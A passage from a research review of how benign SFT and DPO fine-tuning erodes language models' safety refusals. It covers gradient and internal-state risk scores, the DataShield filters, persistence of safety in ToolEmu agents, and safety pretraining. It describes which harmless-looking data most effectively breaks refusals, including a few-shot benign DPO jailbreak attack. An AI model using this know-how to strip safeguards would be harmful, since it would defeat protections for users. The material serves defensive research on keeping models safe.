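In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a measure, self-influence, that needs no harmful examples for comparison. It is the squared length of an example's gradient, $\langle g(z), g(z)\rangle$. They reasoned that an aligned model should already fit ordinary safe examples easily, so an example with an unusually large gradient is an outlier and may pull the model away from its safe behaviour.

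More than 90% of the highest-scoring examples had very short answers. When Guan and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with SFT on randomly chosen examples whose answers had fewer than four tokens, refusals fell sharply, but the model's harmful answers also shrank to a word or two. They again explain this by shallow alignment, since a very short answer concentrates the whole update on the opening tokens.

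They then added a term to the score that grows with answer length. SFT on the 100 top-scoring examples raised the average harmfulness grade, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.18 to 3.47 with Alpaca and 3.71 with Dolly. With 100 random examples, the average was 1.13 for Alpaca and 1.21 for Dolly. Because the added term directly raises the scores of long answers, these results don't isolate the effect of being an outlier.

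All of the 100-example sets reduced the model's general ability. Its score on a conversation benchmark fell from 5.40 out of 10 to between 2.91 and 4.06. The random sets reduced general ability the most but barely affected safety, so the drop in general ability does not fully explain the loss of refusals.

### Similarity to the original safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that later fine-tuning data is most disruptive when it resembles the data that taught the model to refuse. Developers rarely publish that data, so the team did their own safety training, using SFT to train pretrained Llama 2 models on general chat data mixed with safe answers to harmful prompts. For each later dataset, they made separate models with the safety examples most similar to it, least similar to it, or chosen at random.

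The table shows the share of harmful answers after further SFT, for models with 5,000 safety examples.

| Model and later data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, Samsum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, Samsum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The least similar safety data gave the lowest rate of harmful answers in every row, and again in all four runs with only 1,000 safety examples. The effect is consistent in direction but modest. The largest gap, 10.3 points for the 13B model on Samsum, overstates the effect because the 13B models already differed before any later tuning. Those with the most similar safety data gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time on average, compared with 10.3% for those with the least similar.

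The amount of safety data mattered at least as much as which examples were chosen. Using all 7,700 or so safety examples brought the 7B model down to 32.3% after training on Alpaca and 29.7% after training on Samsum, lower than any subset of 5,000 did.

Customers would find this property hard to use because they would need access to the original safety data. A company that tunes its own models could compare a new dataset with its safety data and choose a starting model accordingly, as Hsiung and colleagues recommend to tuning services.

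### Giving every example a risk score

The early measures were good at finding a small, damaging set of examples, but that doesn't mean they can rank a whole dataset. To test this, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, ranked a dataset with each method, took five groups of 1,000 examples from evenly spaced points in the ranking, and tuned a separate model on each group with SFT. If a method ranks the data well, ASR should fall steadily from the first group to the last.

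Their own method starts from two directions in the space of weights. The "danger" direction is the change in the weights after SFT on harmful answers, and the "safety" direction is the change after DPO on safety pairs. An example's risk is

$$
\sum_m \langle \widehat{\Delta W}_m(z), \hat V_{\text{danger},m}\rangle - \langle \widehat{\Delta W}_m(z), \hat V_{\text{safety},m}\rangle ,
$$

where $\Delta W_m(z)$ is the change that one training step on the example makes to weight matrix $m$, and the hats mean that each matrix has been scaled to length 1. Without that scaling of the updates, short answers distorted the ranking, much as they had for Guan and colleagues.

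These are the results for Qwen3-8B on Dolly, with the riskiest group first.

| Score | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| He and colleagues, gradients | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| He and colleagues, internal states | 9.6% | 16.4% | 52.2% | 27.6% | 25.6% |
| Guan and colleagues | 48.4% | 34.7% | 7.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
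| Safety reward model | 59.8% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Across three aligned models and two datasets, the new score produced a steady fall in 10 of 12 settings. The gradient score from He and colleagues did so in one of six, and the score from Guan and colleagues in none. For Qwen3-8B, the examples that the older gradient score ranked as most dangerous were among the safest.

The 10 of 12 figure somewhat overstates how reliable the method is. The method has to compute gradients at a point in training where the model's safety is sensitive to small changes, and Wang and colleagues sometimes passed over their first choice of starting point because it did not rank the data consistently. A new user would not know in advance which starting point works, and would also need a run on harmful data, a run on safety pairs and a pilot run on the new data before scoring anything. The scores do carry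 over between models, though. Scores from Qwen3-8B correctly ordered all five groups for the 32B version, where ASR fell from 28.9% to 2.0%.

The last row of the table is for the safety reward model, which scores only how safe each example's text looks. On average it separated the first and last groups by 43.8 points, close to the 49.9 for the new score. Some of the most damaging examples in Alpaca and Dolly may therefore contain slightly unsafe text, and studies that don't clean these datasets first may be measuring more than the effect of benign data.

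Wang and colleagues also tracked the weights during training. In Qwen3-8B, most of the movement along the danger direction happened while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 with little further movement. A model can be close to losing its refusals while its answers still look fairly safe.

### Filtering out the risky examples

Two separate teams published filters called DataShield in 2026, and both tested them only with SFT. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores training examples using the difference between a model's internal states when it complies with harmful requests and when it refuses them. An example scores highly if the model's state for the answer lies further in the direction of compliance than its state at the end of the prompt. The team tuned aligned models on 10,000 examples, with and without the riskiest 20%. The table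 gives ASR on a set of direct harmful requests.

| Model and data | Before tuning | All examples | Riskiest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |

Filtering helped in every row, but only the first model ended up close to where it began. The paper also tests Qwen2.5 on Dolly, but two of those rows exactly repeat figures from the Llama 3 results, probably by mistake.

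This outcome suggests that the risk is spread beyond a few bad examples, at least in Dolly. If a few examples caused nearly all of the damage, removing a fifth of the data should have restored most of the lost safety.

In *DataShield*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) sought a risk score that one team could compute once and others could reuse. They took internal states from Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models and found 16 main directions of variation for safe answers and 16 for unsafe ones. An example's risk is the share of its internal state's squared length that lies in the unsafe directions minus the share in the safe ones, averaged over the three models.

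Four other models were then tuned on Alpaca and Dolly. Averaged over all the models and two sets of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 48.0% with the full data, 42.4% after removing a random 20%, and 15.1% after removing the riskiest 20%. General instruction following barely changed. The comparison omits the untuned models, so it doesn't show how much of the 15.1% was drift.

The filter also takes fairly little compute. For about 14,000 Dolly examples and a 27B target model, it ran in 64 minutes and used 48 GB of GPU memory, compared with 503 minutes and 168 GB for the gradient method from He and colleagues.

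### Tracing drift through a million examples

Computing a gradient for every example in a full training mixture used to be impractical. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas et al., 2026) made it feasible by computing gradients only for the last four blocks of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and storing them in compressed form. Eight H100 GPUs processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public SFT mixture, in about an hour.

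Reddy and colleagues first checked whether the method could trace a known cause. Earlier research had shown that SFT on insecure code can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, so they compared the gradients of that code with the gradients of the resulting bad answers. Given one insecure example and an otherwise similar secure one, the method scored the insecure one higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model. Guessing would achieve 50%. Insecure code isn't benign data, but the test shows that tracing accuracy can vary a lot between models.

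They then removed the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. The table shows how often an automatically optimized jailbreak succeeded after SFT on each version.

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Filtered by a language model judge | Filtered by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
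| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Over-refusal changed little, so the models did not become safer by refusing everything. These figures measure resistance to jailbreaks, not responses to plain requests. Tulu 3 also contains safety examples, so the results are evidence about how to build a training mixture, and only indirect evidence about drift from harmless data.

The filter removed about 40% of the two main safety collections, twice the overall rate, including some plain refusals. An example about a crime can have a gradient similar to that of an unsafe answer even when the response is a refusal. The models still became safer overall, but anyone using such a filter should check which examples it removes.

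Among the harmless data, the filter removed 19.4% of one set of grade-school word problems but only 7.9% of a set of harder mathematics. It was also more likely to remove simple requests for a Python function and solutions in which code had failed to run. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce immediate compliance. Length alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the removed examples were clearly shorter in only 6 of 11 major subsets, and Zhang and colleagues found that their riskiest examples tended to have longer answers.

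### What a preference pair adds

All of these scores treat an example as a prompt with one response. A DPO update depends on two, so the same reasoning gives a different score. Let $r$ be a refusal of a harmful prompt $x'$ that is not in the dataset, and let $K(r, y)$ be the overlap between the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(r\mid x')$ and that of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. From the DPO update, one small step on a pair changes the log-probability of the refusal by about

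$$
\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\bigl[K(r, y_w) - K(r, y_l)\bigr].
$$

A refusal becomes less likely if it has more in common with the rejected response than with the chosen one. Features that both responses share largely cancel out because they affect both terms about equally.

The SFT findings should therefore carry over differently to preference tuning. Lists should have little effect when they appear in both the chosen and rejected responses, even if every response in the dataset is a list, but they could still matter when they appear mainly in the chosen responses, because the update then rewards the format itself. The same applies to short answers and cheerful openings. None of the studies above tested this prediction, and the approximation covers only a single small training step.

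### Refusals on the rejected side

Refusals are the clearest example of a feature that can appear mainly on one side of the preference pairs. Suppose a company wants its assistant to stop refusing to explain how to kill a frozen process. It collects similar prompts and marks the helpful answers as chosen and the needless refusals as rejected. Every label is correct, but if the dataset contains no harmful prompts, nothing in the training loss helps preserve the refusals the company wants to keep.

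The toy model shows why such pairs may do more damage than brand-voice pairs. In that model, the log-odds of assent were 1 minus 5 times a request's harm feature, which was 1 for a harmful request. If the frozen-process question has a harm feature of 0.4, because it sounds a little alarming, its log-odds are $1 - 2 = -1$ and the model assents only 27% of the time.

Suppose training continues until the log-odds of assent for that question have risen by 4. Assent reaches 95%, as the company wanted. Gradient steps divide the change between the two weights in proportion to the features, 1 and 0.4, so the general tendency to assent rises by 3.45 and the weight on harm moves from $-5$ to $-3.62$. For a truly harmful request, the log-odds rise from $-4$ to about $0.83$, which raises assent from 1.8% to 70%. The same rise of 4 produced only 50% in the earlier example, where the training prompts had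 no harm feature. Training on alarming but harmless prompts therefore makes the model more agreeable and also weakens its response to harm itself.

Refusals are short and repetitive, which adds to the effect. Suppose a pair reaches a log-ratio gap of 20, half of it from a 200-token answer becoming more likely and half from a ten-token refusal becoming less likely. On average, each token of the answer becomes about 5% more likely, while each token of the refusal becomes 63% less likely. Refusals also tend to repeat the same few phrases, so different pairs lower the probability of the same words. The rejected responses in a tone dataset don't share phrases in this way.

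*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* found that tuning Llama 3.1 8B to refuse fewer harmless requests cut the over-refusal rate from 8.8% to 0.4%, while the attack success rate rose from 11.3% to 87.3%.

A dataset can acquire the same imbalance by accident, as the Chatbot Arena votes did because voters disliked refusals. Editing for style could also create it. If editors keep choosing the crisper of two answers, the rejected ones will contain more warnings, disclaimers and suggestions to consult a professional, and the model may learn to leave out cautions even where they are needed. The evidence so far concerns outright refusals, so the effect on warnings and hedges is still a prediction.

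### What to check before training

The easiest check is to count refusals among the chosen and rejected responses. A developer can find them with a classifier or a language model, then sort the pairs that contain them by whether the prompt is harmful.

| | Refusal is rejected | Refusal is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | A safety pair with its labels reversed if the chosen response complies. Correct or remove it. | A safety pair if the rejected response is less safe. The dataset is not purely benign. |
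| Harmless prompt | Discourages refusing in general. Include it only to fix a measured over-refusal problem. | Teaches over-refusal. Usually remove it. |

Chance is unlikely to explain a large imbalance between chosen and rejected refusals. If 300 pairs each contain exactly one refusal and the labels don't depend on refusal, about 150 refusals should be chosen and 150 rejected, and a split beyond roughly 167 to 133 would be unusual. A split of 280 to 20 would mean that the labels are strongly related to refusal, whatever the dataset's stated purpose.

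The same count works for warnings, list formatting and openings such as "Sure" or "Of course". The difference between the chosen and rejected responses is what matters, and a count over the whole dataset would miss it. Pairs with two refusals are worth checking separately because they risk likelihood displacement.

Checking for harmful text is necessary but not sufficient. Guan and colleagues found that commercial moderation tools flagged far fewer of the selected examples than of openly harmful ones, and the language model judge in the Tulu 3 experiment made little difference to three of the four models. The safety reward model that Wang and colleagues tried did much better. Ranking examples by a reward model's graded score and reading the worst few hundred is probably a better use of time than relying on a yes-or-no filter.

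A developer with access to the weights can also compute a gradient score for both responses in a pair and subtract one from the other. At the speed Reddy and colleagues reached, scoring the roughly 122,000 responses in UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs would take about eight minutes on the same eight GPUs, if the responses are of similar length. The score would need testing first, because even the published SFT scores often fail on a new model. One test would be to tune three copies of the model, one on the highest-scoring pairs, one on the lowest-scoring and one on a random set of the same size, and compare their ASR. If ASR does not differ in the expected order, the score is no basis for deciding which pairs to drop.

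## When safety survives later helpfulness training

Safety can last through later preference tuning. Plaut used DPO to train four language-model agents to act safely and then to be more helpful. On average, they kept 84% of the safety gain from the first round. The result concerns careful tool use, not refusals in chat, and the helpfulness training may have been too weak to do much damage. Other teams found that agents carried out more harmful requests after SFT or reinforcement learning on harmless tasks.

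### Training on safety, then on helpfulness

The agents worked in ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 multi-step tasks. One language model acts as the agent, and another simulates the results of its tool calls. An evaluator model then scores the transcript from 0 to 3, separately for safety and helpfulness. The safety score depends on the likelihood and severity of harm from the agent's actions. The helpfulness score measures only whether the agent got the task done, because Plaut removed all mention of safety from the original scoring instructions.

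In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, for a named patient, but doesn't give the amount. The original Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and overwrote an existing medication order, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the new dose, scoring 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. An agent that looks up what it needs before acting can score 3 on both.

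Plaut had expected helpfulness training to erode safety, as it does in chat. But all four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4) started with little safe behaviour to lose in ToolEmu, so they first went through a round of safety training.

The training data came from 27 models, each of which attempted every task. Two evaluators, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored all the transcripts. For the safety dataset, Plaut paired transcripts of the same task whose safety scores differed by at least 2 points, and he built the helpfulness dataset the same way from helpfulness scores. Each run used 72 tasks for training and the other 72 for testing, with three random splits. The evaluator whose scores were not used to train a model judged it, so a model couldn't do well just by learning one evaluator's quirks. All runs used LoRA, with beta at 0.05 or 0.1, and the safety-trained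 model was the reference model for the helpfulness round.

The helpfulness pairs weren't strictly benign, since a chosen transcript could include a risky action. But the two scores were almost uncorrelated in the training data (R² = 0.01), so the pairs did not consistently favour risky or careful agents.

### How much of the safety gain lasted

Plaut defines the persistence of safety at a given beta as

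$$
\text{Persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)},
$$

where $S$ is safety training alone, $H$ is helpfulness training alone, and $S,H$ is safety training followed by helpfulness training. A value of 1 means that the helpfulness round cost no safety. A value of 0 means that the model ended up no safer than one that had only helpfulness training.

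For Llama at beta 0.05, the mean safety scores were 2.46 after safety training, 2.39 after both rounds and 1.495 after helpfulness training alone. Persistence is therefore $(2.39 - 1.495)/(2.46 - 1.495) = 0.895/0.965 \approx 0.93$. Swapping the two goals in the formula gives the persistence of helpfulness through later safety training.

| Model | Safety persistence, beta 0.05 | Safety persistence, beta 0.1 | Helpfulness persistence, beta 0.05 | Helpfulness persistence, beta 0.1 |
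|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.89 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Phi 4 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 1.05 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| *Average* | *0.84* | *0.84* | *0.11* | *0.04* |

The average was the same at both values of beta. Larger LoRA matrices gave similar averages of 0.80 and 0.92.

The 84% figure averages two rather different results. Calculated from Qwen's scores alone, average persistence is about 1.0 at both betas, which means no loss of the safety gain. Calculated from GPT-5 mini's scores, it is about 0.7, so most of the gain still survived. Each evaluator judged a different set of trained models, so the gap could come from the judging or from the training data.

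### Whether the helpfulness training was too weak

The scores behind the persistence figures, averaged over the four models and both evaluators, give a reason for caution.

| Training | Safety, beta 0.05 | Helpfulness, beta 0.05 | Safety, beta 0.1 | Helpfulness, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None (starting models)* | *1.35* | *2.22* | *1.35* | *2.22* |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 | 1.46 | 2.21 |
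| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 | 2.18 | 1.69 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 | 2.05 | 1.83 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 | 2.12 | 1.70 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 | 1.97 | 1.71 |

Helpfulness training on its own did not make the models more helpful, possibly because they had little room to improve. They had more room in the second round, after safety training at beta 0.05 had cut helpfulness by 0.73 points, but helpfulness training recovered only 0.14 points. Since it barely improved helpfulness, it isn't surprising that it left safety mostly intact.

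Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective but has not ruled it out. The restraint from the reference model can't fully explain why helpfulness training changed the models far less than safety training did, because both rounds had the same restraint. The helpfulness datasets were also nearly as large as the safety ones, with 10,151 pairs against 11,073 for one evaluator and 12,889 against 13,380 for the other. A better test would continue the helpfulness training until helpfulness returned to its starting level and then measure how much safety was left.

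The near-zero helpfulness persistence means only that models with safety training last were about as unhelpful as models with safety training alone. Later safety training had no helpfulness gain to erase, because the weak helpfulness training had produced none over the starting models.

Across all the training runs, changes in safety and helpfulness fell close to a downward-sloping line (R² = 0.77). Training on both goals at once gave a result on the same line, even though the data included transcripts from models such as GPT-5.1 that scored well on both. The combined datasets had only 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, so Plaut could not tell whether this result came from too little data, DPO itself or a real conflict between the goals. Most of the line's length comes from the contrast between runs with and without safety training, so it is better evidence that this safety training reduced helpfulness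 than that helpfulness training reduces safety.

### How this fits with the results from chat

These findings are compatible with the evidence that chat models lose refusals, because ToolEmu mostly tests whether agents handle legitimate requests carefully. An agent could keep asking for missing doses while becoming more willing to write malware. The DPO-aligned chat model in *When Safety Routing Breaks* lost its refusals after SFT on Alpaca, so both the training and the test differed from those here.

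Using the same 72 tasks in both training rounds may also have helped Plaut's agents stay safe, because the second round compared the model with its safety-trained reference on the tasks where it had learned caution. Training on harmless chat pairs makes no such comparison on harmful prompts.

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent in chat. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and LoRA on safety pairs and then on helpfulness pairs, using two public datasets with separate safety and helpfulness labels. They measured the scaled margin on held-out safety pairs, which shows how much more the trained model favours the safer response than the original model did. They did not have the model write answers. The last row below gives the result of applying the persistence formula to their margins.

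| | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin after helpfulness training only | −0.362 | 1.318 |
| Safety margin after safety training only | 0.925 | 14.071 |
| Safety margin after safety, then helpfulness | 0.707 | 16.930 |
| Persistence | 0.83 | 1.22 |

The HH-RLHF figure almost matches the average for the agents. In PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness training strengthened the preference for safer responses, even when it came first. This suggests that the responses labeled more helpful in that dataset also tended to be safer.

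The margin doesn't measure how often a model refuses, though. A model can favour the safer of two fixed responses and still write a harmful one of its own, particularly if training has made both fixed responses less likely. In the first row, where the margin is negative, helpfulness training alone moved an already aligned chat model away from the safer response in about 59% of the HH-RLHF safety pairs.

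### Agents that became less safe

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents carry out requests that are harmful in themselves. They used SFT to train aligned models on harmless demonstrations of web browsing or coding, with no safety examples.

| Model | Training tasks | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
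| Llama 3.1 8B | Web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Code | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4 9B | Web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| GLM-4 9B | Code | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Code | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | Code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

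Every model completed more harmful tasks after tuning, but refusal rates didn't always fall. On the web tasks, Qwen refused more often after tuning and still completed four times as many harmful tasks. Before tuning, it had neither refused nor completed about 83% of them, so much of its apparent safety was incompetence. Llama and Gemini are clearer examples of drift because their refusals also fell sharply. An agent's ASR can rise because the agent is more capable, refuses less, or both, and only the refusal rate helps to separate these causes.

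*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train agents that search Wikipedia before they answer. The reward depended on answering trivia or general-knowledge questions correctly, with a small penalty for bad formatting and no term for safety. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the next table shows harmful answers to two sets of harmful requests and accuracy on TriviaQA.

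| Version | Harmful answers, RRB | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model without search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 39.2% |
| Search agent, no tuning | 29.1% | 27.3% | 45.5% |
| Search agent, tuned with PPO | 32.4% | 36.3% | 54.9% |
| Search agent, tuned with GRPO | 23.0% | 20.0% | 54.7% |

Giving the model a search tool reduced its safety more than tuning did. PPO then made the agent somewhat less safe, partly because the agent searched more often and used more unsafe queries. GRPO, a related method that scores several answers to the same question against one another, made the agent safer than before tuning and equally accurate. The GRPO run also used a penalty five times as strong for diverging from the reference model and an extra term against likelihood displacement, so it isn't clear which difference protected safety.

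Zhan and colleagues also trained a PPO agent on a mixture that included harmful requests, rewarding it for safe and helpful answers and for safe search queries. Its rate of harmful answers fell to 2.2% on RRB and 0.2% on StrongREJECT, and its accuracy on TriviaQA did not drop. The tradeoff in ToolEmu therefore does not hold for all agents.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also seems to weaken safety in chat less than SFT does, though it can still weaken it. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average after such training in mathematics or coding and rose by about 25 points after SFT. But the average includes pretrained models that rarely refused to begin with. For the aligned Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised harmful answers from 9.9%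 to 15.7% on the largest test set, with little change on the four smaller ones. Two SFT versions of the same model reached 27.5% and 50.3% on the largest set, though they were trained on different data.

### Building safety in during pretraining

Safety may also last longer if a model learns it before chat training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the same web text. In some versions, they rewrote harmful pages to explain the dangers, turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and added educational texts about ethics.

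All the models then had instruction tuning that included safety examples, after which their attack success rate was low. The final step was supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K alone.

| Pretraining text | ASR after SFT on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and ethics texts | 20.0% |
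| All of these, with harm tags and filtered generation | 8.4% |

Removing harmful pages without replacing them made the models more fragile. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model needs some exposure to harmful subjects to learn how to respond to them. Together, the rewritten pages, refusals and ethics texts cut the final attack success rate roughly in half.

The last row adds protection during generation. A special token marks harmful passages in the pretraining data, and when the finished model writes an answer, a search procedure repeatedly discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that token. Part of the low ASR therefore comes from filtering the output rather than from refusals that survived tuning. Still, the filter depends on the model retaining the link between the token and harmful text. When the team introduced the token only during instruction tuning,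 ASR after the mathematics round was about 30%, so the link lasted better when the model had learned it in pretraining.

A follow-up by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when the safety material began. With ordinary generation, the models were safest after the mathematics round if the material began about 20% of the way through pretraining. With filtered generation, they were safest if it began at the start. Neither study tested DPO, and the models were small, so it remains open whether a large model would show the same benefit after preference tuning.

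### What may make safety last

No study has varied the likely causes one at a time, so the conditions below are hypotheses.

Safety may last when the later preferences are neutral about it. Cho and colleagues derived a result for reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the reference model. In its simplest form, the change in the average safety of a model's responses to a prompt is

$$
\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w = e^{g/\beta},
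$$

where $s$ is how safe a type of response is, $g$ is how often it earns the reward, and the averages are over the starting model's own responses. If safety and reward are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

Suppose an agent handles a task carefully half the time, and training gives successful attempts ten times the weight of failed ones. If careful and risky attempts succeed equally often, the agent remains careful half the time. If 40% of careful attempts and 60% of risky ones succeed, their total weights are $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 = 4.6$ and $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 = 6.4$, and the careful share falls to 42%. DPO optimises the same objective, so the near-zero correlation in Plaut's data may help explain why safety lasted. By contrast, the Chatbot Arena votes strongly disfavoured refusals. But the formula describes an ideal end point and omits side effects through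 shared parameters, so neutral preferences alone can't guarantee that a chat model will keep its refusals.

Overlap between the two training rounds may matter for that reason. If using the same tasks in both rounds helped preserve the safety of Plaut's agents, helpfulness training on different tools and tasks should reduce it more.

A strong original safety signal could help too. Before the helpfulness round, the safety margin in PKU-SafeRLHF was about 15 times as large as in HH-RLHF, and only the HH-RLHF margin shrank. That comparison is confounded, because the helpfulness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF also favoured safer responses. Training models on different amounts of safety data from one dataset, then on the same helpfulness pairs, would isolate the effect.

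The wording of refusals may also affect whether safety survives. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that hard refusals, which use stock wording, are easy to learn and easy to overwrite because they have little connection to the request. They used SFT to teach pretrained models either hard refusals or explanations of why each request was harmful, then continued SFT on benign data. Mistral 7B's rate of harmful answers rose from 23.9% to 86.5% with hard refusals and from 10.5% to 70.1% with explanations. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rates rose from 49.3% to 74.8% and from 28.8% to 58.7%. Both models ended up safer with explanations, but mainly because they had started safer. Explanations clearly reduced the increase only in a third set of runs, which used safety prompts from the BeaverTails dataset. In those runs, the rate rose by 26 percentage points with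 explanations and 38 with hard refusals.

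## Whether mixing safety pairs back in preserves safety

Safety pairs can make a poorly aligned model much safer, but there is little direct evidence that they protect an aligned model's refusals during later preference tuning. The outcome depends heavily on what the pairs contain. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024) found in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* that DPO on an even mix of helpfulness and safety pairs left a model less safe than DPO on helpfulness pairs alone. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* that about 2,000 well-chosen pairs produced most of the gain in four aligned models' resistance to jailbreaking.

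### Mixing, a later stage and replay

A developer can mix safety pairs with the benign pairs in one run, or finish the helpfulness training and then run DPO on safety pairs alone. Another method, safety replay by SFT, adds safe answers to the later training data.

Mixing safety pairs back in returns harmful prompts to the DPO loss. Suppose the shoe retailer adds a pair in which a user asks for malware, the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one is working code. The pair starts with a scaled margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. If the brand-voice pairs then erode refusals until the log-ratio gap on the malware pair reaches −20, its margin at beta 0.1 is −2 and its weight rises to 0.88, so the push towards refusing gets stronger as refusals weaken. A separate safety stage can't respond this way because it starts after refusals have already eroded.

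To show that safety data preserves refusals, researchers need an aligned starting model, a run on benign data that weakens its refusals, and a matching run with safety data added. Most of the experiments below started with models that often answered harmful requests, so they show how to add safety rather than how to preserve it.

### Safety pairs in the same run

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained an early version of Cohere's Aya 23 8B on three mixtures in six languages. The first had only 5,457 safety examples. The second had the same number of safety examples plus 30,000 general ones, so 15% of it was safety data. The third had 60,000 general examples and no safety data. The general data came from UltraFeedback, with new responses for the languages other than English. GPT-4 chose the preferred responses in the safety data.

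The starting model followed instructions but gave harmful answers to 31% of the test prompts. These are the results for the 15% mixture.

| Training | Harmful answers | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| *None* | *31.3%* | |
| SFT on randomly chosen responses | 21.0% | 58.8% |
| SFT on preferred responses | 13.6% | 67.4% |
| SFT on preferred responses, then DPO | 14.2% | 71.0% |
| DPO only | 22.4% | 48.0% |

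SFT on preferred responses achieved nearly all of the safety improvement. At all three safety shares, DPO without that SFT round left the rate of harmful answers roughly 8 to 10 percentage points higher than SFT followed by DPO did. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the safety share, though, because the mixtures' total size also varied, from 5,457 to 60,000 examples.

The DPO round after SFT is also a small test of whether safety is preserved. It made the model more helpful and raised the rate of harmful answers by only 0.6 points overall, although the rate in French rose from 15.5% to 18.4%. Human raters judged a smaller sample and found harmful answers in 25.6% of cases after SFT and 30.5% after DPO, so some safety may have been lost. Showing that the safety pairs limited the loss would require a DPO run from the same SFT model with only general pairs.

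Zhang and colleagues got a much worse result from mixing. They started with the pretrained Mistral 7B, ran SFT on general and safety data, and then trained on 30,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and 30,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF. They gave the finished models prompts designed to draw out harmful text, and a classifier judged whether the responses were harmless.

| Preference training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness score, AlpacaEval 2 |
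|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness pairs only | 62.9% | 11.0 |
| DPO, safety pairs only | 96.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO, both | 39.7% | 14.7 |
| IPO, both | 89.8% | 13.2 |
| BFPO, both | 95.2% | 13.3 |

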